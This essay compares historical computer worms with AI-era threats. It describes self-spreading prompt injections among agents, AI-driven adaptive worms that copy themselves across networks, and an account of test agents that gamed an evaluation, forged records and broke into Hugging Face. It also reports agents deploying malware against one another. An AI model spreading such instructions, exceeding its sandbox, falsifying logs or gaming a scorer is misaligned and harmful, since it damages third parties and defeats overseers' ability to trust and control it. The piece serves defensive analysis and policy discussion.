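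The same value can be estimated from how the worm worked. Each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second, out of roughly 4.3 billion possible ones, of which at least 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines:

```
β ≈ 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion ≈ 0.07 per second
```

The two estimates would match if about 88,000 machines had been vulnerable, which is plausible because Moore and colleagues say their count was too low.

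With one infected machine at the start and N at 75,000, the model gives about 130 infections after one minute, about 14,000 after two minutes, and 90 per cent of targets after 2 minutes 45 seconds. The real worm spread more slowly in its later stages because its traffic clogged the network, but it still passed 90 per cent within 10 minutes. Code Red doubled every 37 minutes, and by the same calculation it would take about 13 hours to reach 90 per cent.

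Administrators could do something useful in 13 hours, but Slammer spread too fast for them to stop it. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved the network but came too late to prevent the infections. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. A response team can still help with the clean-up, but it can't telephone people quickly enough to contain the worm.

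### One dominant system

In September 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk. Most of the world's desktop computers ran Windows, so an attacker who found one flaw could use it almost everywhere. They compared this to a crop monoculture, which a single disease can destroy. They wanted governments to use a wider mix of systems, and Microsoft to make it easier for rival products to work with its own.

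The epidemic model supports part of this argument. If the internet had been more varied and fewer machines had the flaw, Slammer's random attempts to spread would have succeeded less often, so β would have fallen in proportion to N. The table shows the results, assuming that nothing else changed and the network did not clog.

| Machines with the flaw | Infected at the 90 per cent point | Time to reach it |
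|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 67,500 | 2 min 45 s |
| 37,500 (half) | 33,750 | 5 min 12 s |
| 3,750 (one in twenty) | 3,375 | 43 min |

Splitting the machines evenly between two systems would have halved the damage from a worm that attacked one of them, but it would have given defenders only about two and a half more minutes. Variety is therefore much better at limiting the size of an outbreak than at giving people time to respond. Less popular systems are also vulnerable. Moore and colleagues warned that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour.

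In 1989 Spafford opposed promoting incompatible systems as a defence, because shared software and expertise had helped people across the country defeat the Morris worm together. But by 2003 he was noting that the variety of operating systems in 1988 had kept the worm to at most 10 per cent of the internet, and that later worms could spread more widely because the internet had become more uniform.

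Variety also has drawbacks that the model leaves out. The vendor that needed 12 patches for one fix was slow partly because its products were varied. A company that runs two systems has two sets of flaws to repair, and a thief who needs only one way in can use a flaw in either system. The trade association that published the report by Geer and colleagues also represented some of Microsoft's rivals, though that doesn't affect the arithmetic. The argument for variety is strongest for worms, where the main danger is that all systems fail at once.

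### Microsoft's change of policy

In January 2002, after Code Red and other attacks, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to prioritize fixing security problems over adding features. The company then stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months while its developers took security training and searched their code for flaws.

Microsoft's review missed the flaw that the Blaster worm used in August 2003, which was still present in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows released after the review. But Microsoft had published a patch for that flaw nearly four weeks before Blaster appeared, and a patch for the flaw Slammer used six months before Slammer appeared. Those patches could have protected most of the victims of both worms.

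Microsoft therefore had to improve security on its customers' computers as well as in its own offices. In October 2003, it began releasing patches on a monthly schedule. In August 2004, a major update to Windows XP urged users to accept automatic updates and turned on, by default, a firewall that blocked unsolicited connections. In the epidemic model, both measures reduce N before an outbreak starts. If 95 per cent of the machines vulnerable to Slammer had installed the patch, the last row of the table would have applied.

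Worms on the scale of Blaster became less common after 2004, and these changes probably helped. But criminals were also learning that they could make more money from quiet infections, which sent spam or stole passwords, than from worms that made the news. So the decline is only partly evidence that the defences worked. Conficker still infected millions of Windows machines from November 2008, the month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw the worm first used.

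### Machines left unpatched

WannaCry, which struck on 12 May 2017, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It spread through a Windows flaw, using an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked. Microsoft had released a patch for supported versions of Windows about eight weeks earlier, but the worm still reached more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. It slowed sharply through luck, when a security researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before it ran.

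After the Morris worm, Spafford argued against blaming victims for not installing the patch, because many sites lacked the money or expertise to install every fix, or ran specialised software that prevented it. The same was true of many organisations in 2017. A hospital can't always restart a scanner when a patch arrives, and a patch may stop old equipment from working. Other devices, including many of the cameras that the Mirai botnet took over in 2016, had no automatic updates.

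Six weeks after WannaCry, NotPetya used the same flaw, and many machines still lacked the patch. It also collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others on the same network, including ones with the patch. One unpatched computer could therefore be enough to bring down a whole company. The Morris worm had spread in much the same way 29 years earlier, through a combination of software flaws, passwords and trust between machines, but NotPetya was built to destroy data. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion.

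NotPetya also exposed a weakness in automatic updating. The attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military hackers, broke into the company behind a popular Ukrainian accounting program and sent the worm out through the program's updates. Customers who installed those updates promptly were among the first victims.

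## Can AI agents spread worms?

Prompt worms (text that agents copy to one another) and adaptive worms (malware that plans each attack) have both spread in laboratories. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) treats them as separate families, and they need different defences. A prompt worm can spread between computers that have no conventional flaw, as long as their agents follow instructions in text from strangers. An adaptive worm needs flawed computers, but they don't have to be running agents.

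### Text that copies itself

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated the first prompt worm in 2024 and named it Morris II. They attacked email assistants that store messages in a database and look up relevant ones when writing an answer. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* quotes Nassi's account of how it spread. The attacker sends an email containing the prompt, and the assistant stores it. Later, a user's request makes the assistant retrieve that email and pass it to the model (GPT-4 or Gemini Pro in these tests). The prompt overrides the model's safety training, and the model writes an answer that contains private data from other emails and a copy of the prompt. When the assistant sends this answer to someone else, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the cycle repeats. In a second version, the researchers hid the prompt in an image.

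Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* traces Morris II and the 1988 worm to the same problem, an overlap between data and control. But the researchers never tested Morris II on a publicly available email assistant, and nobody had found it outside the laboratory, according to IBM's *생성형 AI 시스템을 표적으로 삼는 악성 AI '웜'을 개발한 연구진*. The experiment therefore showed that this design could spread a worm, but not how many real products would.

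OpenAI found a simpler kind of copying in June 2026, while it was training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, its automated attacker. The company had added a requirement that the injection also make the agent repeat it where other people or agents could see it. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes a simulated case in which a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email asked for a reply in Spanish that quoted the original message in full. The assistant complied, so its reply carried the injection to the next reader. People routinely quote the message they are answering, so a filter would have little basis for blocking the reply.

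Other cases did more damage. A fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Another injection made an agent remove a security check from a program's build script. The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and a longer attack through the workplace chat program Slack worked on GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulation. In *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, Cross (2026) points out that each published example shows one agent making a copy, not a chain of agents infecting one another. A chain is harder because the copy has to work on an agent with a different task and instructions.

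### A chain of agents

A prompt worm can persist between conversations in OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running autonomous agents. OpenClaw takes a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character and goals, and inserts it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation. If a stranger's message gets the agent to add text to this file, that text becomes part of the agent's standing instructions.

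*ClawWorm* (Zhang et al., 2026) showed that attacks could spread among OpenClaw agents through conversations in messaging apps and through malicious add-ons. When an agent ran contaminated installation instructions, its files were infected immediately. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL, studied only spread through conversation, using a simplified version of the OpenClaw setup.

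In their main experiment, two agents start out connected to each other, each with its own computer. Each agent has ten turns to send messages and edit files. The researchers then erase the conversation and check the second agent's files. They count the agent as infected if the files contain the virus and would probably make the agent spread it. If it is infected, they connect it to a clean agent for the next round.

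The team tested four viruses that each made agents take a different action: creating a file advertising a cryptocurrency, altering a programming tool, deleting the user's files, or installing software from an unknown source. To produce them, the team had a language model revise each message repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best. All four survived at least five rounds. A fifth virus, meant to steal secrets, failed repeatedly on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

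Agents with the virus in SOUL.md, which holds their standing instructions, infected the next agent in 55 per cent of meetings. When the virus was in another file, the rate fell to 17 per cent, mainly because the agent started up and never mentioned the virus. An agent designer could therefore slow such a worm considerably by stopping agents from editing their own standing instructions.

Susceptibility also varied by model, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the viruses even when the researchers put them in its own SOUL.md, and it warned the other agent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a coding task spread the viruses less, mostly because they focused on the coding and failed to pass the message on.

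In a second experiment, six agents worked as a team on software. One was infected from the start with a belief it was supposed to spread. A love of whales spread easily, and some agents abandoned their work to write software for translating whale calls. A belief in AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some infected Gemini agents discussed isolating colleagues who hadn't adopted the belief, though seriously harmful actions were rare. When the first agent could contact only one colleague, the belief rarely spread beyond that colleague.

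Beliefs also changed as agents passed them on. In the chain experiment, a message about American dominance gradually turned into advice about the importance of Linux, the operating system on the agents' computers. Messages lasted best when agents copied them word for word.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, with tens of thousands of them at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of it and tried to evolve viruses that would spread through posts, but failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, other posts competed for their attention, and when agents reposted a virus, they diluted it too much to infect others. The researchers had moderate success only after adding a conventional attack, in which an installation script overwrote the agent's SOUL.md, so that once an agent ran the script, infection no longer depended on persuading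 it.

They also searched 1.4 million real Moltbook posts made up to 18 March 2026. After removing one large spam campaign and filtering the rest, they found about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that tried to make agents spread something. In the most prominent case, a post asked agents to write in a particular forum and to attach the same invitation to all their future posts. Seven accounts posting in a regular, synchronised pattern produced most of the activity. A few other agents obeyed, but they stopped soon after the seven did.

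A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted a little longer. It was also popular among people, who may have told their agents about it. Agents other than its main promoter wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing its installation command.

This is better evidence about ordinary conditions than the chain experiment, because the agents had different owners, tasks and models, and nobody had arranged for them to meet. It suggests that sending spam from a few accounts was easier than starting a worm. But the search began with phrases used in explicit requests to repost text or change an agent's instructions, so it could have missed a worm that spread as discreetly as the email OpenAI quoted.

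### One paragraph of warning

The simplest defence in *Mind Viruses* was a paragraph added to SOUL.md, warning the agent that self-spreading ideas existed and instructing it to refuse any request both to do something and to pass the request on. With this paragraph added, the four action viruses stopped spreading. Sometimes the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the virus from its files.

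The researchers then evolved new viruses to overcome the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, none had spread beyond the first new agent, though one infected that agent about 5 per cent of the time.

A paragraph in the prompt may not protect agents in general. The researchers ran the harder test only on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had already refused every openly harmful belief. They also used no established jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat other defences that rely on prompt wording.

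The warning also depends on the agent noticing a request to spread something. Papadopoulos and colleagues think it worked because their viruses died out unless they contained an open request to spread. OpenAI's email injection didn't need one, since it presented the copying as formatting and didn't need to be stored in the agent's memory. It is unclear whether the warning would stop that injection. A stricter warning might, but it could also block ordinary office requests, such as one to tell the team about a new deadline and ask them to tell their contractors.

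A defence against a worm can be useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. Someone attacking a single agent needs to succeed only once, but a worm has to succeed repeatedly, usually with the same text, on agents its author has never tested. A warning that fails one time in twenty could therefore be enough to stop an outbreak, even though it would be poor protection for a bank account.

### How many contacts a prompt worm needs

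The epidemic model for Slammer describes how fast a worm grows. A simpler quantity, the reproduction number, shows whether it grows at all:

```
R = c × p
```

Here c is the number of new agents that an infected agent contacts before someone cleans it up, and p is the chance of infecting each one. The worm spreads if R, the average number of new infections each infection causes, is above 1, and dies out if R is below 1.

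At the 55 per cent rate from the chain experiment, the threshold is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8 contacts. Some infected agents had the virus in a less effective file, though. These made up 12 per cent of the cases, and including them lowers the average rate:

```
p = 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50
```

That raises the threshold to two contacts. The table uses the 55 per cent rate and starts from one infected agent. Its last column shows the share of agents that must be immune, for instance because of a warning that always works, to bring R down to 1.

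| New agents contacted | R | Infections in the fifth generation | Immune share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | None |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 12 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.5 | About 5,000 | 82% |

The 55 per cent infection rate comes from meetings in which two mostly idle agents had ten turns each to talk. A real contact is often one message to an agent that is busy with something else, so the real rate may be lower. An outbreak looks likely at 55 per cent, since an agent that answers email could easily contact ten others in a day. But if the chance of infection were 5 per cent, an infected agent would need to contact more than 20 others for the outbreak to grow.

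The number of contacts also depends on how long the infection lasts. An infected agent that contacts one new agent a day reaches 30 in a month if nobody clears its memory, but only one if its owner resets it every night. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once a virus is common, owners would have to reset most infected agents at about the same time, or the agents still infected would reinfect the clean ones.

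A worm can spread across two types of AI agent even if it would die out in either type alone, so a company that tests each type separately could wrongly conclude that both are safe. Suppose each infected email assistant infects 0.6 other email assistants and 0.5 coding agents, and each infected coding agent infects 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 email assistants. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, but together each infection leads to 1.1 others. Matsuoka works through a similar example with invented figures, in which two groups with reproduction numbers below 1 have a combined reproduction number of 1.092. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store reduces it to 0.381.

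### Malware that plans each attack

Adaptive worms have developed quickly. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. Black, Stickland and colleagues concluded that none posed a credible threat, though all were improving rapidly. In May 2026 Euronews described a newer test in which a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single prompt.

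That model made a working copy of itself in 33 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a somewhat different task, installing a Qwen model on other machines, and succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the best result for Anthropic's models a year earlier was 6 per cent, and that experts think it is too soon to panic.

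*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. The test used an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted vulnerability. Some of these were well-known software flaws, including the one WannaCry used, and others were configuration mistakes.

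The worm started on one machine with no knowledge of the network. It scanned for other machines, chose one, tried a way in, and tried something else when that failed. After taking full control of a machine, it installed a copy of itself there, which looked for further targets. The copies shared stolen passwords and avoided attacking the same machine at the same time.

The worm's language model needs a powerful graphics processor of the kind found in data centres, so an ordinary office computer can't run it. When the worm infected a machine with such a processor, it installed the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to it. The attacker therefore didn't have to pay for computing power or have an account with an AI company.

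The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings about them.

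The test network was easier to attack than a real company's would be. Every machine was vulnerable, and none had software to detect or block an attack. On a real network, the worm would have to find weak machines among well-protected ones, and its repeated failures might alert someone. The program around the model, which included a library of attack guidance, also took a great deal of expert work to build, so these results don't mean that anyone could download an open model and release a worm.

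Other conditions made the result more impressive. The worm used an unmodified open model from 2025 that fits on a single processor, and better models have appeared since. The researchers left out features that would have helped the worm hide or resist removal, and nobody helped it during the seven days. It rewrote its own code several times to get around obstacles, which is why the researchers kept their containment controls outside the virtual machines.

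The worm spread slowly. It grew from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every 38 hours on average, though it may have spread faster before it ran short of targets. Code Red doubled in minutes and Slammer in seconds. A response team could do a lot in 38 hours if someone noticed the worm.

### Fifteen television boxes

Anthropic published a report on self-replicating AI on 12 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the company ran separate experiments on different parts of the problem, and no worm spread through televisions in any of them. Many readers nevertheless thought Anthropic had built a worm that infects televisions. The Free Press Journal's *What Are Self-Replicating AI Worms?* describes an experimental worm "capable of spreading across internet-connected televisions", while CBS News'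 *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) was more careful.

In one experiment, researchers divided a model among 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens would take 17 minutes, and a job needing 20,000 tokens would take 14 hours. In another experiment, a small model set up the software for running a language model on eight of nine types of hardware.

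The replication test used eight simulated Android devices in a data centre rather than television boxes. Each had a debugging connection deliberately left open, much like the mail option that the Morris worm used. An open model called GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the devices, so it ran elsewhere and installed a much smaller model on each of them. No other open model that Anthropic tested could complete the sequence without help from GLM-5.2.

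Models small enough to run on the devices therefore can't yet do the whole job. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if progress continued at the same rate. One result suggests a worm could also improve as it spread. When new copies received records of what earlier copies had done, their success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent, according to 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*.

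Even then, each new copy might take days. Kimwolf, a conventional botnet mentioned in the same article, has infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes, so criminals can already take over many of these boxes without AI. An AI agent's ability to work out how to attack an unfamiliar machine would be more useful against company networks, where the computers vary and the data is worth more.

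### What carries over from 1988

Patching is still worthwhile against an adaptive worm, which can exploit unpatched systems just as the Morris worm did. Patching one flaw won't stop a worm that can look for another, as Guan and colleagues argue, but the worm still can't enter a machine that has no flaw it can exploit. Even in a network where every machine was vulnerable, the worm failed to copy itself to more than a third of them. Owners now have to fix passwords and settings as well as publicized flaws. They also have less time than WannaCry's victims had, because an adaptive worm could read about a new flaw and start using it within days.

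The monoculture argument applies to prompt worms but less well to adaptive worms. If half the agents on a network run a model that refuses to spread a prompt worm, the worm has about half as many agents to infect. An adaptive worm can attack both Windows and Linux machines, so a mix of systems limits it much less.

Another close parallel is trust between machines, which helped the Morris worm spread. In the chain experiment, agents tended to believe messages from other agents, and infections fell when the researchers described the connection as a social network. Agents that treated every message as if it came from a stranger would be harder to infect but worse at working together.

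The comparison is weaker for antivirus programs, which often recognise malware by its code, because an adaptive worm writes new attacks for each target. But some parts of the worm stay much the same. The one that Guan and colleagues built has to carry its controlling program and, on powerful machines, a language model that takes up many gigabytes, whereas Slammer was 376 bytes long. A company could watch for multi-gigabyte transfers, and for office computers that suddenly start sending queries to a graphics processor. The prompt worms that spread best were those that agents copied exactly, so a messaging service could search for long passages that keep reappearing. An attacker could avoid this by having each agent reword the text, but that might weaken the worm, since rewording diluted the beliefs in the chain experiment.

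The worm's need for stolen computing power is a weakness as well as an advantage. If defenders disabled every infected machine that runs the model, the remaining copies would have nothing to plan with. This contradicts Guan and colleagues' claim that disabling any subset of infected machines would leave the others working. Defenders should probably protect their most powerful processors first and stop ordinary computers from connecting to unfamiliar ones outside the network.

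An outbreak among agents that share a hosted model is easier to stop than the Morris worm was, provided someone reports it to the right company. In 1988 nobody could change every copy of the vulnerable mail program at once, but a company that hosts a model for millions of agents can update it for all of them almost at once. OpenAI is now training its models to resist self-copying injections, and a provider could also block a known worm's text or suspend an account that sends it. The provider can't, however, reach agents that run an open model on their owners' computers, or control a worm that carries its own model. If a worm relies on a stronger model hosted by someone else, as with GLM-5.2 in Anthropic's test, the host can cut it off, but anyone with enough hardware can run another copy of that model.

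The 1988 comparison also assumes that a person releases the worm. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of Claude had competing goals for rewriting the same program in another language. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another.

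## Does the comparison hold when the AI system itself causes the breach?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The Morris worm of 1988 followed code that a person had written and released, but OpenAI's agents picked their own target. This makes it harder to say who the attacker was and what we can learn from the worm as a precedent.

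### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. The instructions warned that any other method would count as a failure, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

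Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. The test's creators put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93 per cent were among those 198.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they all used the same internal service to download software packages.

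### The break-in

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in the package service for other agents. More than 50 agents joined within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some assigned work to others, and some ran experiments because the results might help the rest, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks.

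The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would review the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get past one. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the supposed check worked.

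On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain administrator-level access to parts of its live infrastructure. They also copied four private code repositories. More than 90 per cent of the agents then active on the message board took part.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. The attack had already faded when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

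### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. It announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported it to law enforcement and said it didn't know which model was responsible. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

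OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's staff followed up on an alert and found agents that had broken into the company's own research systems. They then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

OpenAI had missed better chances to stop it. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity late that month. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to agents using the package service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It blocked the flaw they had used, started a fresh copy of the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents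 were exchanging messages again the next day.

### What remains in dispute

The accounts differ on why the agents broke in. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that they did so to get the test's solutions. METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 per cent were classified as mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30 per cent as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The difference matters for prevention because a company can keep solutions away from the systems it tests, but an agent trying to learn how it will be marked may have reason to search almost any computer.

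They also disagree about whether the agents understood that they were cheating. Fortune (2026) suggested that they may not have. METR's evidence suggests that they did, since agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system. But in about 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

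A third disagreement is about whether the records are reliable. OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the recorded result of a command. These falsifications were small, obvious tests, but they appeared in transcripts OpenAI had supplied, so an investigator would want to know which records to trust.

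METR's findings have limits. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. METR says that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### The most consequential hack since 1988?

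At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, called the break-in the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm. He was referring to how the attack would change people's thinking about infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026).

The comparison would be wrong as a claim about damage, because NotPetya cost more than $10 billion and nothing published about the Hugging Face break-in suggests harm on that scale. It is plausible but unproven as a prediction about people's thinking. The Morris worm matters today largely because of the response teams that were set up after it, and those teams took more than a decade to work well.

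The table compares the two events on the points that matter most for drawing lessons.

| | Morris worm, 1988 | Hugging Face break-in, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Morris released the worm deliberately, for reasons nobody has established | OpenAI told agents to hack test programs, and the agents chose Hugging Face |
| Containment | None | An isolated test environment with a shared service that agents had already taken over once |
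| Flaws used | Familiar weaknesses that vendors and administrators had left in place | Exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws |
| Detection | Within hours, because infected machines slowed down | Hugging Face noticed within days, and OpenAI identified its agents a week later |
| Clean-up | Administrators at the infected sites, helped by university programmers | Hugging Face rebuilt its affected systems, and OpenAI rebuilt its own |

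In both cases, outsiders had to clean up after somebody else's program. The cases are most alike in that both had warnings beforehand. Experts in 1988 knew about the weaknesses the worm used, and OpenAI's staff knew that agents had abused the package service, though they didn't know about the next flaw in it.

The biggest difference is that the agents didn't copy themselves. OpenAI had started every one of them and could shut them all down, which nobody could do to the worm. Information spread among them instead. About a fifth of the agents on the message board were involved in the attack before one confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and nearly all of them were involved within hours. Blocking one agent in such a group does little good once it has shared what it found.

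The two events also need different kinds of investigation. Programmers in 1988 could disassemble the worm and see exactly what it would do. Investigators can't tell why OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face just by reading the code that ran them, so they also need the agents' written reasoning and training history.

Joyce's main practical advice was to install patches on internet-facing devices immediately, without testing them first. An untested patch may crash a system, but Joyce now considers that a smaller risk than leaving the flaw open. NotPetya is a reason for some caution, because it arrived through a software update. Faster patching also wouldn't have closed flaws that nobody had reported, but it might have helped OpenAI on 19 July, when agents used a recently published flaw to extend their control of its research systems.

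### A normal accident?

The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term "normal accident" in the 1980s. In a system with many closely connected parts, small faults can combine in ways nobody foresees, so occasional serious accidents are a normal result of the design. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, an essay by a historian of hacking, applies this idea to the break-in. It argues that people should expect such incidents and even welcome them, because an accident lets institutions prepare before someone attacks on purpose. It recommends building rapid-response networks for AI agents now, because the teams founded after 1988 took a long time to trust one another.

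Several facts support this reading. The break-in involved impossible tasks, a shared service, long-running agents and a mistaken belief about the scorer, and it might not have happened if any one of these had been absent. Similar accidents came to light that summer. Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer rejected it. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and Meta reported a similar breach, according to Insider.gr's *Η επίθεση στη Hugging Face σηματοδοτεί την έναρξη μιας επικίνδυνης εποχής κυβερνοεπιθέσεων*.

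But some of these accidents had simple causes. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had given them some. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. In the British tests, the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access but didn't say what they could use it for. Clearer instructions and a check of the network settings might have prevented much of this, so not every such accident should be treated as inevitable.

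Critics of OpenAI object that calling the breach an accident obscures the company's own decisions. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, reports that many observers thought OpenAI called the event "unprecedented" to blame its AI for choices that executives and engineers had made. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also held people responsible. He said in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* that OpenAI's engineers had made mistakes and that break-ins by autonomous agents must stay illegal.

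The critics have the stronger case for the period after 5 July. Although nobody could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about an imaginary scorer, OpenAI knew that agents had seized control of the package service. It still restarted the tests within two days with another copy of the same software. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and still don't know how to prevent one. If so, developers had good reason to run fewer agents at once and watch them more closely.

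Perrow's theory doesn't excuse the people in charge, either. He argued that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because their accidents were both unavoidable and too harmful. On this view, if an accident is normal, that is a reason to ask whether anyone should be running the system.

People can accept the critics' objection and still build the institutions the essay recommends. After the Morris worm, the US government both funded a response team and prosecuted Morris. The institution AI most obviously lacks is an independent investigator. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for inquiries that could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, a question that METR's own inquiry at OpenAI excluded. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*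 wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies won't agree.

### Three lessons for AI that misbehaves unprompted

Williams-King and colleagues argued in January 2025 that security history also applies to AI systems that nobody is attacking. Their first lesson concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. They compare it to internet routing, where each network operator announces which destinations it can reach and the others mostly believe it. A dishonest operator can therefore announce a false route and divert other people's traffic. Security researchers want operators to prove their claims cryptographically. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that AI developers will likewise need some way to verify results instead of trusting the score.

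OpenAI's investigation supports the diagnosis. During training, one agent had to recreate a hidden software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the break-in. Unlike the dishonest operator in the internet example, who starts with a motive to cheat, the agent was trained by a process that rewarded cheating nobody wanted.

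The break-in also shows a weakness in the proposed remedy. The agents believed that a verifier would inspect their work, so they tried to forge the evidence. A verifier and its records therefore have to be out of the agent's reach.

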